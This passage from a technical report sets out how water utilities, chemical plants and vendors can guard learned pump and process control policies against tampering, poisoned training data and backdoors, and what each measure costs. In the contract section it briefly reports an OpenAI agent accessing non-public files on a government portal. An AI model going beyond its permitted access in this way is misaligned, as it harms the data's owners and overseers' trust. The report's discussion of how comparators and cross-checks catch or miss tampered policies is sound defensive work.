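Training the same network from three random seeds gives almost no protection against tampering, because all three policies come from the same simulator, data and software. The cross-check helps only if the policies are kept as separate as independent retraining requires, above all by training them in different simulators.

A different person should convert and install each of the three policies, using a separate device. If one engineer converts all three with the same program and loads them from the same laptop, malware on that laptop can alter them all. The utility should also update one policy at a time and wait a few weeks before updating the next, so that a tampered update is compared with two older policies that the attacker may not have altered.

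### False sensors and a corrupted comparator

The policies all read the same sensors, so false readings can cause errors in all of them. If a tampered pressure sensor shows 4 bar when the true pressure is 2, three untampered policies may all slow the pumps, and the comparator will detect no disagreement. Where one reading is critical, the utility can install three sensors and use the middle value, as NASA did on the F-8.

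It can also check readings against each other. If the meters show 100 litres a second more entering a tank than leaving it, the tank should gain 30 cubic metres in five minutes. That would raise the level of a tank with a surface area of 400 square metres by 7.5 centimetres. If the level sensor shows no change, at least one reading is false or there is a leak. A tamperer who falsifies the flow and level readings consistently will pass this check too.

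Anyone who controls the comparator can send the pumps any command and report that the policies agree, without having to corrupt a policy. The comparator should therefore run on its own device, with no remote access and with software short enough for an engineer to read in full. The pumps should accept commands only from it or from the fallback controller. Once a month, staff can feed it a false disagreement and confirm at the pumps that the fallback has taken over, since a corrupted comparator could falsify its own display.

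## What the measures cost

Under the assumptions below, the six measures described so far would cost the water utility $110,000 to $370,000 to set up and $52,000 to $160,000 a year to run. Most of that would pay for people's time. Very little would go to computing, which together with storage makes up about $70 of the yearly cost.

### A budget for the water utility

The budget assumes that the utility retrains its policy four times a year and that a day's work costs $1,000, whoever does it, so a 5 in a labour column also means five days. In the low case, the utility already has a good hydraulic model, the vendor cooperates and all the tools are free. In the high case, the vendor's run isn't repeatable at first, and the replay and the second simulator each need a commercial licence.

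Google Cloud's price list, *General-purpose machine type family*, gives $0.085 an hour for a machine with two virtual processors. The budget counts that machine as one core and uses this price for computing. For storage, it uses Amazon's price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, as quoted in Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026*.

The computing and storage columns are in dollars per year, based on these published prices. All other figures are assumptions, in thousands of dollars. They are yearly unless marked "once" or "set-up".

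| Measure | Set-up labour | Yearly labour | Computing | Storage | Licences | Outside contracts and equipment | On-site revalidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | 5–20 | 3–10 | under $1 | $6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training record and installation checks | 5–25 | 3–10 | under $1 | under $1 | 0 | 0 | 4–12 |
| Replay | 5–20 | 2–8 | $2 | $2 | 0–10 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent retraining | 10–30 | 8–20 | $17 | $16 | 0–10 | 45–150 once, then 12–32 | 0 |
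| Dividing the training data | 5–20 | 2–8 | $25 | under $1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live comparison | 30–80 | 10–20 | under $1 | under $1 | 0 | 5–25 once | 8–20 |

Most of the yearly labour is checking. Someone spends half a day to two days reviewing each new manifest, and a second person repeats each conversion. The low case for the live comparison includes half a day for each of about 13 false alarms a year, plus a short monthly test. The live comparison needs the second party's policy, so the utility has to pay for independent retraining before it can add the comparison.

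Storage would cost more if the vendor trained on GPUs and kept the rounding logs that Srivastava and colleagues use. Their logs for an image classifier took up 7 TB, which would cost about $165 a month to store.

The budget leaves out the price of the learned controller. It also leaves out security certification of industrial products and compliance with grid security standards, which a plant may have to pay for even with a conventional controller. An operator who needs either would need to add a quote for it to the budget.

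### When computing becomes expensive

Training a control policy can take very little compute. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) describes four building-control policies, each trained in a detailed physical simulator on a laptop. Training took 9 to 25 minutes per case, with two seeds running in parallel. The policies made only one decision an hour, which kept the number of simulated steps low.

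Finer time steps can make a simulator much slower. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* explains that exchanging data with the policy more often may also force the solver to take smaller internal steps. The project it describes used a three-minute control interval, partly to keep the simulation fast.

The utility's hydraulic simulator runs 500 steps a second. A detailed model of a chemical process might manage only one. The table prices the same work in both at Google Cloud's rate:

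| Task | At 500 steps a second | At one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| One training run or replay (10 million steps) | 5.6 core-hours, $0.47 | 116 core-days, $236 |
| Five policies from the second party and four runs with swapped inputs | $4 | $2,126 |
| Thirteen policies on divided data | $6 | $3,071 |
| Testing a policy on 3 million simulated days | $41 | $20,412 |

Amazon's prices give a similar result. Holori's price tracker, *AWS c8i.2xlarge Price*, listed eight virtual processors at $0.3748 an hour in August 2026. At that rate, the slow run would cost about $260. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine* offers spare capacity for up to 91% less, but Google can stop the machine at any time, so a 116-day run would depend on restarting exactly from its checkpoints.

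Even the slow training run costs less than a day of an engineer's time. Testing is the largest computing cost in the table, because a search for one-in-a-million faults needs about 3 million simulated days. Searching for faults ten times as rare costs ten times as much, about $204,000 in the slow simulator.

Simulator licences can cost far more than the computing. A replay takes 116 days on one copy of the simulator, and few operators would wait that long. Finishing in a week takes 17 copies running in parallel. If each copy needs its own licence, at an assumed $10,000 a year, the licences cost $170,000, while the computing still costs $236. Finishing in a day would take 116 copies and $1.16 million in licences. Before choosing a simulator, an operator should ask whether the licence counts users or running copies, and whether the supplier rents extra copies by the week. If the licence counts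 copies and the supplier doesn't rent them by the week, the operator may have to accept a slower replay or replay only a few randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints.

### The second simulator

The second simulator and a separate survey of the pumps are the largest item in both budget cases, at $45,000 to $150,000, about four times the cost of setting up signing and replay together. The assumption behind this item deserves the most scrutiny.

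The relevant published figures come from advanced process control, which mostly means model predictive control and also requires engineers to model the plant. Parasyn, a control-systems integrator, says that a desktop study for an advanced process control project may take three to six months for each unique process. At the budget's rate, one person working full time for that long would cost $65,000 to $130,000. This is only a rough check, because a desktop study isn't the same job as building a simulator, but it suggests that the budget's high case is plausible and that its low case needs a good existing model to start from.

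*MPC saves energy at oilseed processing plant*, from the trade magazine Control Global, puts the cost of a whole project at $125,000, with a calculated return of $162,000 a year. A second simulator could therefore cost about as much as the controller it is meant to check. Signing and replay would be the more expensive part of the low case only if the simulator cost less than $10,000, which seems unlikely for a model that somebody has to fit to a real plant.

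Free software can save some of the work. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of training environments for reinforcement learning, includes a water network that runs on EPANET and comes with realistic demand profiles. For wastewater plants, *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) uses a public benchmark model with 225 state variables and calls it the de facto platform for designing controllers. With either, the second party wouldn't have to write a simulator from scratch, provided the vendor doesn't use the same solver. Someone would still have to measure the utility's pumps and pipes and fit the model to them.

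More accurate simulators cost more. The energy-systems paper reports errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over a two-day validation of its simulator, and mentions the modelling and validation effort. If both simulators had errors of that size, the utility couldn't use them to tell whether a policy was wasting 3% of its electricity. It would need a better calibration or a trial on the real pumps, and the low case doesn't include money for either.

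### Retraining more often

Setting up the measures is a one-time expense, but each retraining requires another round of reviews, replays and tests. In the budget, each round adds $10,000 to $29,000 to fixed yearly costs of $12,000 to $44,000. The table leaves out set-up costs and assumes 30 plant changes a year.

| The utility retrains | Times a year | Signing, training record and replay | All six measures |
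|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | $4,500–23,000 | $22,000–73,000 |
| Quarterly | 4 | $12,000–50,000 | $52,000–160,000 |
| Monthly | 12 | $32,000–122,000 | $132,000–392,000 |
| After every plant change | 30 | $77,000–284,000 | $312,000–914,000 |

The second party accounts for about half the cost of each retraining. A utility that retrained monthly but used the second party only once a year would pay $77,000 to $249,000 instead of $132,000 to $392,000, but poisoned pump data could go unnoticed for up to a year. A reasonable compromise is to use the second party whenever the simulator, the reward code or the training library changes, and to rely on signing and replay when the only change is a few more weeks of historian data.

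Retraining less often to save money can reduce the savings a policy produces. *Advanced Process Control Capital Investment*, a presentation listed by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), reports that more than 65% of advanced control projects reach "zero performance" after 18 to 24 months, largely because nobody does the required maintenance. If learned policies decline in the same way, checks that discourage retraining could eliminate the savings meant to pay for them. A shorter life also raises the yearly cost of set-up. The low case's $110,000 comes to $22,000 a year over five years, but $55,000 a year if the utility abandons the policy after two.

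WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes software for water plants that starts with a year or two of past data and then adapts continuously to new readings, so its policy has no final version to sign. A utility could freeze and check a copy every day, but at the budget's rates, signing, recording and replaying 365 copies would cost at least $900,000 a year. The utility would have to automate nearly all of the checking or ask the vendor to turn off learning between approved updates.

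### Sharing the cost among customers

A vendor with many customers can write the signing software, make its training repeatable and build a comparator once for all of them. But each utility needs its own pump survey, simulator calibration and equipment tests.

Suppose a vendor's 50 customers can share about two-thirds of the set-up cost ($70,000 of $110,000 in the low case and $245,000 of $370,000 in the high case) and half of the yearly cost. With set-up spread over five years, each customer would pay $35,000 to $108,000 a year for all six measures, compared with the $74,000 to $234,000 it would pay alone. Adding more customers would hardly lower this, because nearly all of the remaining cost is specific to each site.

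A control system shared by many plants can be cheap. In *Green AI in Industry*, Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026) studied a system from the start-up Purecontrol that controls the air supply at wastewater treatment plants run by Veolia in France. It forecasts the pollution load with machine-learning models and chooses when to run the blowers. One group of servers, drawing at most 5.6 kW, serves about 500 plants. The system costs each plant about €2,800 a year on average, a figure that is approximate because the contract terms are confidential.

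At that price, Purecontrol could afford shared signing and replay but little else. If it automated everything except a yearly review of each plant's manifest, and each review took half a day to two days, the review would add $500 to $2,000, or roughly 18% to 71% of the present price (taking a euro as a dollar). Purecontrol could not afford a second simulator for every plant.

One altered library at the vendor could reach all 500 plants. Customers might therefore do better to pay jointly for one independent retraining of a typical plant's policy, which could expose a backdoor in the common software. Each site would then check its own calibration files.

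### Savings from learned control

Abitbol and colleagues compared 164 French plants before and after the system took over, using plants that had not yet switched as a comparison group. Full-time use reduced electricity consumption by 5.4% and electricity spending by 8.2%. They estimated the saving at €199 a week per plant, or about €10,400 a year, which leaves €7,600 after the subscription.

The real margin may be smaller. The average plant in the data spends about €1,215 a week on electricity, so an 8.2% saving is about €100. The higher figure may reflect plants or periods with unusually large bills. The system was also switched off 42% of the time after installation, so having it installed reduced spending by 4.6%. On the average bill, that comes to €2,900 a year, barely more than the subscription. Veolia excluded plants serving fewer than 10,000 people or the equivalent because it didn't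 expect the system to be profitable there, even without the cost of any safeguards.

Larger sites have more to spend. RLCore's chief executive told WaterWorld that a new customer's power bill is about a quarter of a million a month, without naming the currency. His company's simulation predicts savings of 15% to 20%, and he says the customer would be satisfied with 5%. A 5% saving would be 150,000 a year, which covers all six measures in the low case ($74,000 a year including set-up) but not in the high case ($234,000).

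At refineries and large chemical plants, the financial benefit of better control often comes from higher output as well as lower energy use. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) puts the usual increase in throughput from advanced process control at 3% to 5%. Yokogawa's *Fundamentals of Advanced Process Control* estimates benefits of up to $2 million a year for a crude distillation unit that processes 140,000 barrels a day. This is a vendor's estimate for conventional advanced control, but if a learned policy did as well, the high-case cost would be about 12% of that benefit. Adding $170,000 for 17 simulator licences would raise the share to about 20%.

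In the oilseed project, a mid-range example, the integrator calculated a payback of 9.2 months and promised the client 18. If a learned policy had the same cost and return, adding signing, the training record and replay would lengthen the payback to between 11 and 20 months. All six measures would lengthen it to 26 months in the low case, and in the high case their yearly cost would use up almost all of the return. Oil & Gas Journal's *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value* describes a typical payback of three to nine months, so buyers may be reluctant to wait much longer.

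### When each measure stops paying

The next table shows the smallest electricity bill at which a 5% saving covers the cost of each measure. The figures are based on quarterly retraining, with set-up costs spread over five years.

| Measure | Cost a year | Smallest yearly bill that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | $4,000–14,000 | $80,000–280,000 |
| Training record and installation checks | $8,000–27,000 | $160,000–540,000 |
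| Replay | $3,000–22,000 | $60,000–440,000 |
| Independent retraining | $31,000–98,000 | $620,000–1.96 million |
| Dividing the training data | $3,000–12,000 | $60,000–240,000 |
| Live comparison | $25,000–61,000 | $500,000–1.22 million |
| All six | $74,000–234,000 | $1.48–4.68 million |

At these bills, the measure uses up the whole saving, so the operator has no financial reason to replace its old controller. To keep three-quarters of the saving, an operator needs a bill four times as large. If the water utility spends $1 million a year on pumping, it saves $50,000. It can afford signing, the training record and replay in the low case, which together cost $15,000, but independent retraining would take most of the remaining $35,000.

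Whether a measure is worth buying also depends on the losses it prevents. It pays for itself if

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the yearly probability of an attack that the measure would stop, *L* is the loss from that attack and *C* is the measure's yearly cost. Nobody has measured *p* for a plant, but the operator can work out how high it would have to be. If a poisoned policy wasted 3% of a $1 million bill, the loss would be $30,000 a year, less than independent retraining costs even in the low case. No probability would justify retraining against that attack alone. If the attack could burst mains and cause $5 million of damage, a probability of 0.6% a year would be enough in the low case and 2% in the high case. A utility whose interlocks and pump drives already rule out that kind of damage therefore has much less reason to pay for a second simulator.

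## Whether utilities and plant operators could adopt the measures

An operator needs the right files, staff and legal rights, as well as money, to carry out a safeguard. Yokogawa trained the agents at Fadhili, and Purecontrol runs one system for about 500 wastewater plants. In such arrangements, the vendor usually has the simulator, the reward code and the training computer. The operator has the plant, the data historian and the budget, so it can start some measures alone but needs the vendor's help to finish most of them.

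| Measure | What the operator can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Sign its historian exports and plant measurements | A list of all the other files, with digests |
| Training record and installation checks | Read back the installed file and test it | A signed record of the training and conversion |
| Replay | Choose the seed and provide a second machine | The files, or access for an auditor |
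| Independent retraining | Write the specification and hire the second party | The policy as a sealed program, and a compiled simulator for cross-running |
| Dividing the training data | Export the log in groups | One policy trained on each group |
| Live comparison | Set the thresholds and provide the fallback controller | A way to check commands before they reach the equipment |

### Staff, data and time

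Utilities adopt new technology slowly. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 84% of the US utilities surveyed took more than a year to move a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 78% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. Respondents partly blamed a shortage of workers with AI skills and a cautious culture. National Grid Partners is a utility's venture-capital arm and invests in AI start-ups. It surveyed innovation leaders, who probably know more about project schedules than about control engineers' security practices, such as checking a file's signature before loading it.

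A slow rollout leaves time for checking. A year-long pilot could include a replay and even the long desktop study that Parasyn describes. The skills shortage is a bigger obstacle. A control engineer can quickly learn to verify a signature, but deciding whether a disagreement between two policies matters requires someone who understands both the pipe network and reinforcement learning.

Record-keeping may be weak too. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's opinion, but an operator can easily test whether it applies to them by picking a night from the past year and asking staff for the policy file that was running, its digest, the sensor readings and the commands. If staff can't produce them, the operator should fix its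 logging before it buys anything else.

Getting data out of a plant is also difficult. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight partner agencies, lists separated networks, proprietary formats and many suppliers among the obstacles. It advises operators to push data out of the control network rather than give outsiders lasting access to that network. Operators can follow this advice by exporting signed data from the historian instead of giving a vendor a permanent remote connection to it.

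When operators can change the controller depends on the process. A water utility can load a new policy at night, when demand is low, while the fallback controller runs the pumps. A chemical plant that runs for months without stopping may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a comparator, but it may still be able to introduce a policy one section at a time, as Yokogawa did at Fadhili.

### What official guidance and law ask for

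CISA's guidance deals directly with AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. It tells operators to ask vendors for:

- a contract that requires explicit details of the product's AI features
- a software bill of materials, and information on where the models are hosted
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
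- a policy that limits how the vendor uses plant data
- operation on site, without continuous access to the internet
- operator control over when AI features are on or off.

The guidance also recommends that operators audit AI systems or obtain proof that the vendor does, log inputs and outputs, test away from live equipment first, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. It mentions data poisoning several times but recommends neither replay nor independent retraining. All of its advice is voluntary.

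Some of the advice is hard to apply to a learned controller. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Approving the water utility's 105,120 yearly decisions at one minute each would take 1,752 hours, about one full-time job, and the reviewer would seldom have grounds to reject a plausible pump speed. CISA also suggests thresholds that bring in a person when something unusual happens. This is more practical, and a comparator's alarm could serve as the trigger.

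CISA also recommends continuously refining models with new plant data. An operator might keep the checking manageable by collecting data continuously but approving new policies only once a quarter.

Other standards and laws cover related ground:

| Text | Who it applies to | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI data security, May 2025 | Organisations that use AI, voluntarily | Track the origin of training data, check digests and sign revisions |
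| NERC CIP-010, version 4 | Companies running the more important parts of North America's bulk power system | Verify the source and integrity of certain software before installing it |
| NERC CIP-013 | The same companies | Keep a purchasing plan that covers software integrity and incident notices from vendors |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Vendors that seek certification, or whose customers demand it | Develop products securely, which includes protecting development computers and signing keys |
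| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Provide security updates, protect integrity and keep a bill of materials, mostly from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in critical infrastructure | Take measures against poisoned data and models, from December 2027 after a postponement |

None of these texts requires replaying a training run or having a second party retrain the policy. Official support for signing is much stronger. A vendor that already protects its development computers for an IEC 62443-4-1 certificate could extend the same controls to its training computer.

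The NERC standards are mandatory for the companies they cover, but a power company might be able to comply without ever checking a policy's signature. The integrity check in version 4 of CIP-010 covers operating systems, firmware, patches, and commercial and open-source applications, when the supplier offers a way to verify them. It does not cover custom software, and a policy trained for one site may well count as custom. CIP-013 requires a purchasing plan but doesn't require the company to obtain particular contract terms. Neither standard applies to water utilities or chemical plants.

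The AI Act may not apply to many control policies either. Its critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The act's introduction describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. A policy that schedules pumps to save electricity probably doesn't fit that description, but the operator and vendor should agree in writing on whether it does. Even for systems in this category, the supplier normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside examiner.

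### Inventories in New York, Arizona and Connecticut

Some US regulators are still trying to find out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every AI system in their operations, its purpose and the level of human oversight. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, quotes the order. In a second filing, each utility must disclose its rules for using AI, including "verification methodologies, pre-deployment testing" and ways to override the system. Both filings are due on 16 November 2026, unless the commission grants an extension.

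WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) says the utilities must report twice a year, and the commission's chair said the same when the commission adopted the order. But according to Ampyx Cyber, the order's text requires only the two November filings. A member of the commission's staff called the inventory "step zero" and said he would propose requiring updates as new uses emerge.

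The filings may reveal few control policies, since the growing uses WXXI News mentions are facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The passages quoted from the order don't mention simulators or training data, but a utility that verifies signatures or replays training could report this under verification methods.

Arizona's inquiry is looser in that it "requests" information from regulated electric and gas companies and the larger water companies. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announces the request and the docket, which she opened on 24 March. According to Ampyx Cyber, Arizona Public Service responded in April, and the commission scheduled a workshop for 21 October with four utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute.

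Connecticut's attorney general and a ratepayer advocate have asked the state's utility regulator for an "extensive" review of AI in electric, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). They also want information on third-party vendors, which could show who trains any control policies (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The regulator has not issued an order.

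Ampyx Cyber points out that a system may change after its inventory is taken. For control policies, a regulator could partly solve this by asking for the digest of each installed file. It could also ask who trained the policy and whether anyone besides the vendor has reproduced it. Publishing exact details of installed software could help an attacker, so utilities should file them confidentially.

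### Contract clauses and evidence

Contracts are the operator's main way to obtain what the law doesn't require. Where possible, each clause should require evidence that the vendor cannot produce alone. For example, a matching digest computed on the operator's own machine is much stronger evidence than a letter in which the vendor says it replayed the run.

| Clause | What the vendor agrees to | Evidence | In CISA's guidance? |
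|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Supply a signed manifest and training record with every policy | The operator's computer verifies both offline | Partly, as a bill of materials |
| Replay | Let the operator or a named auditor repeat the run while the policy is in use | A matching digest from a machine the vendor cannot access | No |
| Comparison | Let the operator query the policy and compare it with others | The operator's log of queries and results | No |
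| Changes | Make no update, and allow no learning on site, without a signed order | A monthly read-back gives the approved digest | Partly, as control over AI features |
| Notice | Report compromised files, keys or training computers within 72 hours | A yearly drill with the named contacts | Partly, as notice of harmful behaviour |
| Switching off | Let the operator use the fallback at any time without losing support | A monthly test at the equipment | Yes |
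| Plant data | Limit use and storage, and delete copies when the contract ends | A list of copies and dated deletion records | Yes |

The comparison clause needs explicit wording because some software licences prohibit benchmarking or reverse engineering. A notice clause helps only after the vendor has discovered the problem. According to Ampyx Cyber, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until 11 August. That case involved a different kind of AI, but a vendor could be just as slow to notice an intruder on its training computer.

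The operator could also hold back part of the price, perhaps 10%, until a replay of the training matches the original run. This would give the vendor a reason to make training repeatable before the deadline.

### A large utility with its own modellers

A large utility could adopt all six measures, perhaps over two years. Its modellers already understand the network, and its purchasing department can require bidders to accept the clauses.

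1. **Replay the vendor's run on the utility's own computer.** The evidence is a matching digest, with a log showing who ran the replay and which manifest they used.
2. **Build a second simulator and retrain the policy.** The evidence is both simulators' errors on plant data that neither team had seen, a written cause for every serious disagreement, and the number of deliberately planted backdoors that the team found.
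3. **Run the second policy as a silent checker.** After several months, it gains the power to hand control to the fallback. The evidence is the disagreement log, the false-alarm count and the signed threshold settings.

The clauses on replay, comparison and changes matter most here. The second simulator may not be independent of the vendor's, because the same few modellers may work on both, so people who did not calibrate the vendor's simulator should build the second one. If the utility trains its own policies, it takes on the vendor's role, and an outside party should do the second step.

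### A mid-sized chemical plant

A mid-sized chemical plant can probably adopt signing, installation checks and a partial replay. It has process engineers but may have nobody who trains policies. Its simulator may also be too slow for a full replay, which takes 116 days at one step a second.

1. **Secure the installation.** Engineers test the limits and the fallback, and a second person verifies the policy file as it loads. The evidence is a signed test sheet and a digest read back from the controller.
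2. **Replay randomly chosen stretches of training.** The vendor first sends the digests of all 1,000 checkpoints, and only then does an auditor choose the stretches. The evidence is the auditor's list of stretches, with the digests obtained for each.
3. **Run the vendor's policy in a process model that the plant already owns**, provided that the model can simulate changes over time. The evidence is a table of energy use, product quality and limit violations in both simulators.

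For the second step, each stretch of 10,000 steps takes 2.8 hours, so 20 stretches take about 56 hours on one copy of the simulator. If someone used a false parameter file during 100 of the 1,000 stretches, the chance of choosing at least one of them is

*1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.*

A single edit to the policy's parameters would affect only one stretch of training, which lowers the chance of catching it to 2%. The auditor should therefore always replay the final stretch, because no later training could undo an edit made there. The auditor should also regenerate the starting network from its seed, because a network tampered with before training would pass a replay that starts from the vendor's copy.

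The third step is useful only if the two models have different origins. A refinery that uses Petro-SIM and buys a policy from Yokogawa should ask whether they do, because Petro-SIM's maker, KBC, is a Yokogawa company.

The plant should ask for the clauses on files, replay and changes. The plant-data clause may matter more to the plant than to a utility, because historian data can reveal a recipe to competitors. The plant can't rely on regulation for any of these protections, since the NERC standards don't apply to it and the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include chemical production.

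### A small water utility

A small utility can't realistically replay or retrain a policy itself, because it may have only one control engineer or rely on a contractor who visits once a week. But it can still check what it installs and limit what the policy can do.

1. **Decide whether it needs a learned policy.** CISA advises operators to consider established technology before anything more novel. The evidence is a written comparison with a cheaper improvement, such as retuning the PID loops or changing the pumping schedule to suit the electricity tariff.
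2. **Keep the old controller as a working fallback, and set limits in the pump drives.** The evidence is a monthly record of someone switching to the fallback and confirming at the pumps that it took over.
3. **Install only a fixed, signed policy that an outside auditor has replayed.** The evidence is an auditor's certificate that names the policy's digest, and a read-back showing the same digest on the controller.

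The utility should insist on the clauses about switching off and changes, and on the auditor's certificate. It has little bargaining power alone, so it could join other small utilities in a tender that includes these terms.

If no vendor agrees, the utility can use the policy to propose a pumping schedule once a day, which a member of staff approves or changes before the old controller carries it out. The staff then review 365 schedules a year instead of 105,120 decisions. They would probably notice a schedule that empties a tank, but not one that wastes 3% of the electricity. Daily schedules also lose some of the benefit of adjusting the pumps every five minutes.

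### A vendor serving many sites

The vendor is the best placed of the four to start, because it already holds the files and can spread the cost over its customers. It can adopt signing, training records and repeatable training on its own, but it needs an outside party for independent retraining.

1. **Make training repeatable.** The evidence is the same policy digest from two machines with different administrators.
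2. **Supply a signed manifest and training record with every policy.** Customers also get a small program that verifies them offline. The evidence is that a customer's engineer can verify a genuine policy and see the program reject an altered one.
3. **Pay an outside party to retrain the policy for a typical site**, using a different solver and training library. The evidence is a report, available to all customers, that names the digests of the policies compared and describes every unresolved difference.

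The vendor should also update a few sites first and wait a few weeks before updating the rest.

The vendor also needs contract clauses. It should ask the company that supplies its solver for signed releases, prompt notice of any compromise, and permission for an auditor to run the software. Without that permission, the vendor may promise a replay that its software licence forbids. It can ask customers for confidentiality and a promise not to train an imitation of its policy.

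### Escrow, a shared laboratory or an auditor

A vendor has good reason to keep its simulator and reward code private, since they may be most of what it sells. An outside organisation could check both without passing them on to customers.

In escrow, a neutral company stores the training files and releases them only under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a suspected attack. This is probably the simplest arrangement, and it preserves evidence that a vendor might otherwise lose or delete. But storing the files does not by itself reveal tampering. The deposit may also be incomplete, so the escrow company should use it to retrain the policy once on a clean machine and check that the result matches the delivered policy.

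An accredited auditor would visit the vendor, replay the run and report only the digests and the result. The auditor would need access to the files for only a few days. Choosing a standard to accredit auditors against is difficult because, according to CISA, current international AI standards are broadly aligned to ordinary IT systems. An auditor who depends on the vendor for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient. Customers could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor from a list, with the vendor paying a fixed fee.

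A shared test laboratory would do more, because it could keep its own simulators for common types of plant and retrain policies independently. If 50 utilities shared a contract of $45,000 to $150,000 for a second simulator, each would pay $900 to $3,000, plus the cost of fitting the simulator to its own site. Sharing would work best for wastewater plants and water networks, which vary less from site to site than chemical plants do.

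The laboratory would also become a target. CISA warns that network diagrams, logic diagrams and similar engineering files stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and the laboratory would hold them for many sites. An error in its simulator would affect every customer's check. The laboratory could test policies on generic plant models and leave each site's real parameters with the operator, but it would then miss false calibration files.

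An auditor's replay combined with escrow looks like the best starting point for most operators, because it needs no new simulator and reveals little to customers. It cannot detect a poisoned input, however, so a laboratory becomes worthwhile once enough similar sites use the same vendor.

### The case for spending on safety limits instead

An operator could reasonably decide to spend all of this money on interlocks, limits in the pump drives and a good fallback controller. A limit works whether a harmful command comes from a backdoor, a programming mistake, a broken sensor or an intruder on the control network. It doesn't require the vendor's cooperation, and an engineer can test it by commanding a pump to exceed it, whereas no test can prove that a policy has no backdoor.

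The financial argument for relying on limits instead of independent retraining is also strong. Once limits rule out burst mains and similar damage, a poisoned policy can do little more than waste energy. At the water utility, that waste would cost less than the retraining.

However, a limit stops only the harms that an engineer has anticipated. Suppose the pump drives limit a pump's speed and how fast that speed changes. A policy that decides every five minutes could still start and stop the pump six times an hour, or 144 times a day, and wear out its motor without breaking either limit. The engineer can add a limit on daily starts, but an attacker who knows the limits can look for harm that they still allow. Poor product quality at a chemical plant is harder to prevent with limits, because quality may depend on many readings over several hours.

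Operators can also detect waste by comparing the policy with conventional control. Suppose a utility runs its fallback controller on one randomly chosen day a week, and its electricity use per cubic metre of water varies by 5% from day to day. If the days are independent, a year of 52 fallback days and 313 policy days gives the difference in average consumption with a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. A policy that wastes 3% would show a saving of about 2%, clearly below the 5% the vendor promised. The test costs about a seventh of the $50,000 annual saving, or $7,100 a year. It takes months to produce a result, however, and cannot distinguish tampering from a poor simulator.

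The fallback also depends on staff keeping their manual skills. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant operator that relies on the fallback therefore has to keep using it, which is another reason to run it one day a week.

Limits and a tested fallback should come first at all of these sites because they prevent the worst damage from many causes. Signing and installation checks should come next, since they cost much less than a second simulator and make an incident easier to investigate. Replay is worth adding wherever the vendor can make training repeatable. Independent retraining makes sense mainly where a policy could cause large losses without crossing any limit, or where many sites use the same vendor's policy and can share the cost.
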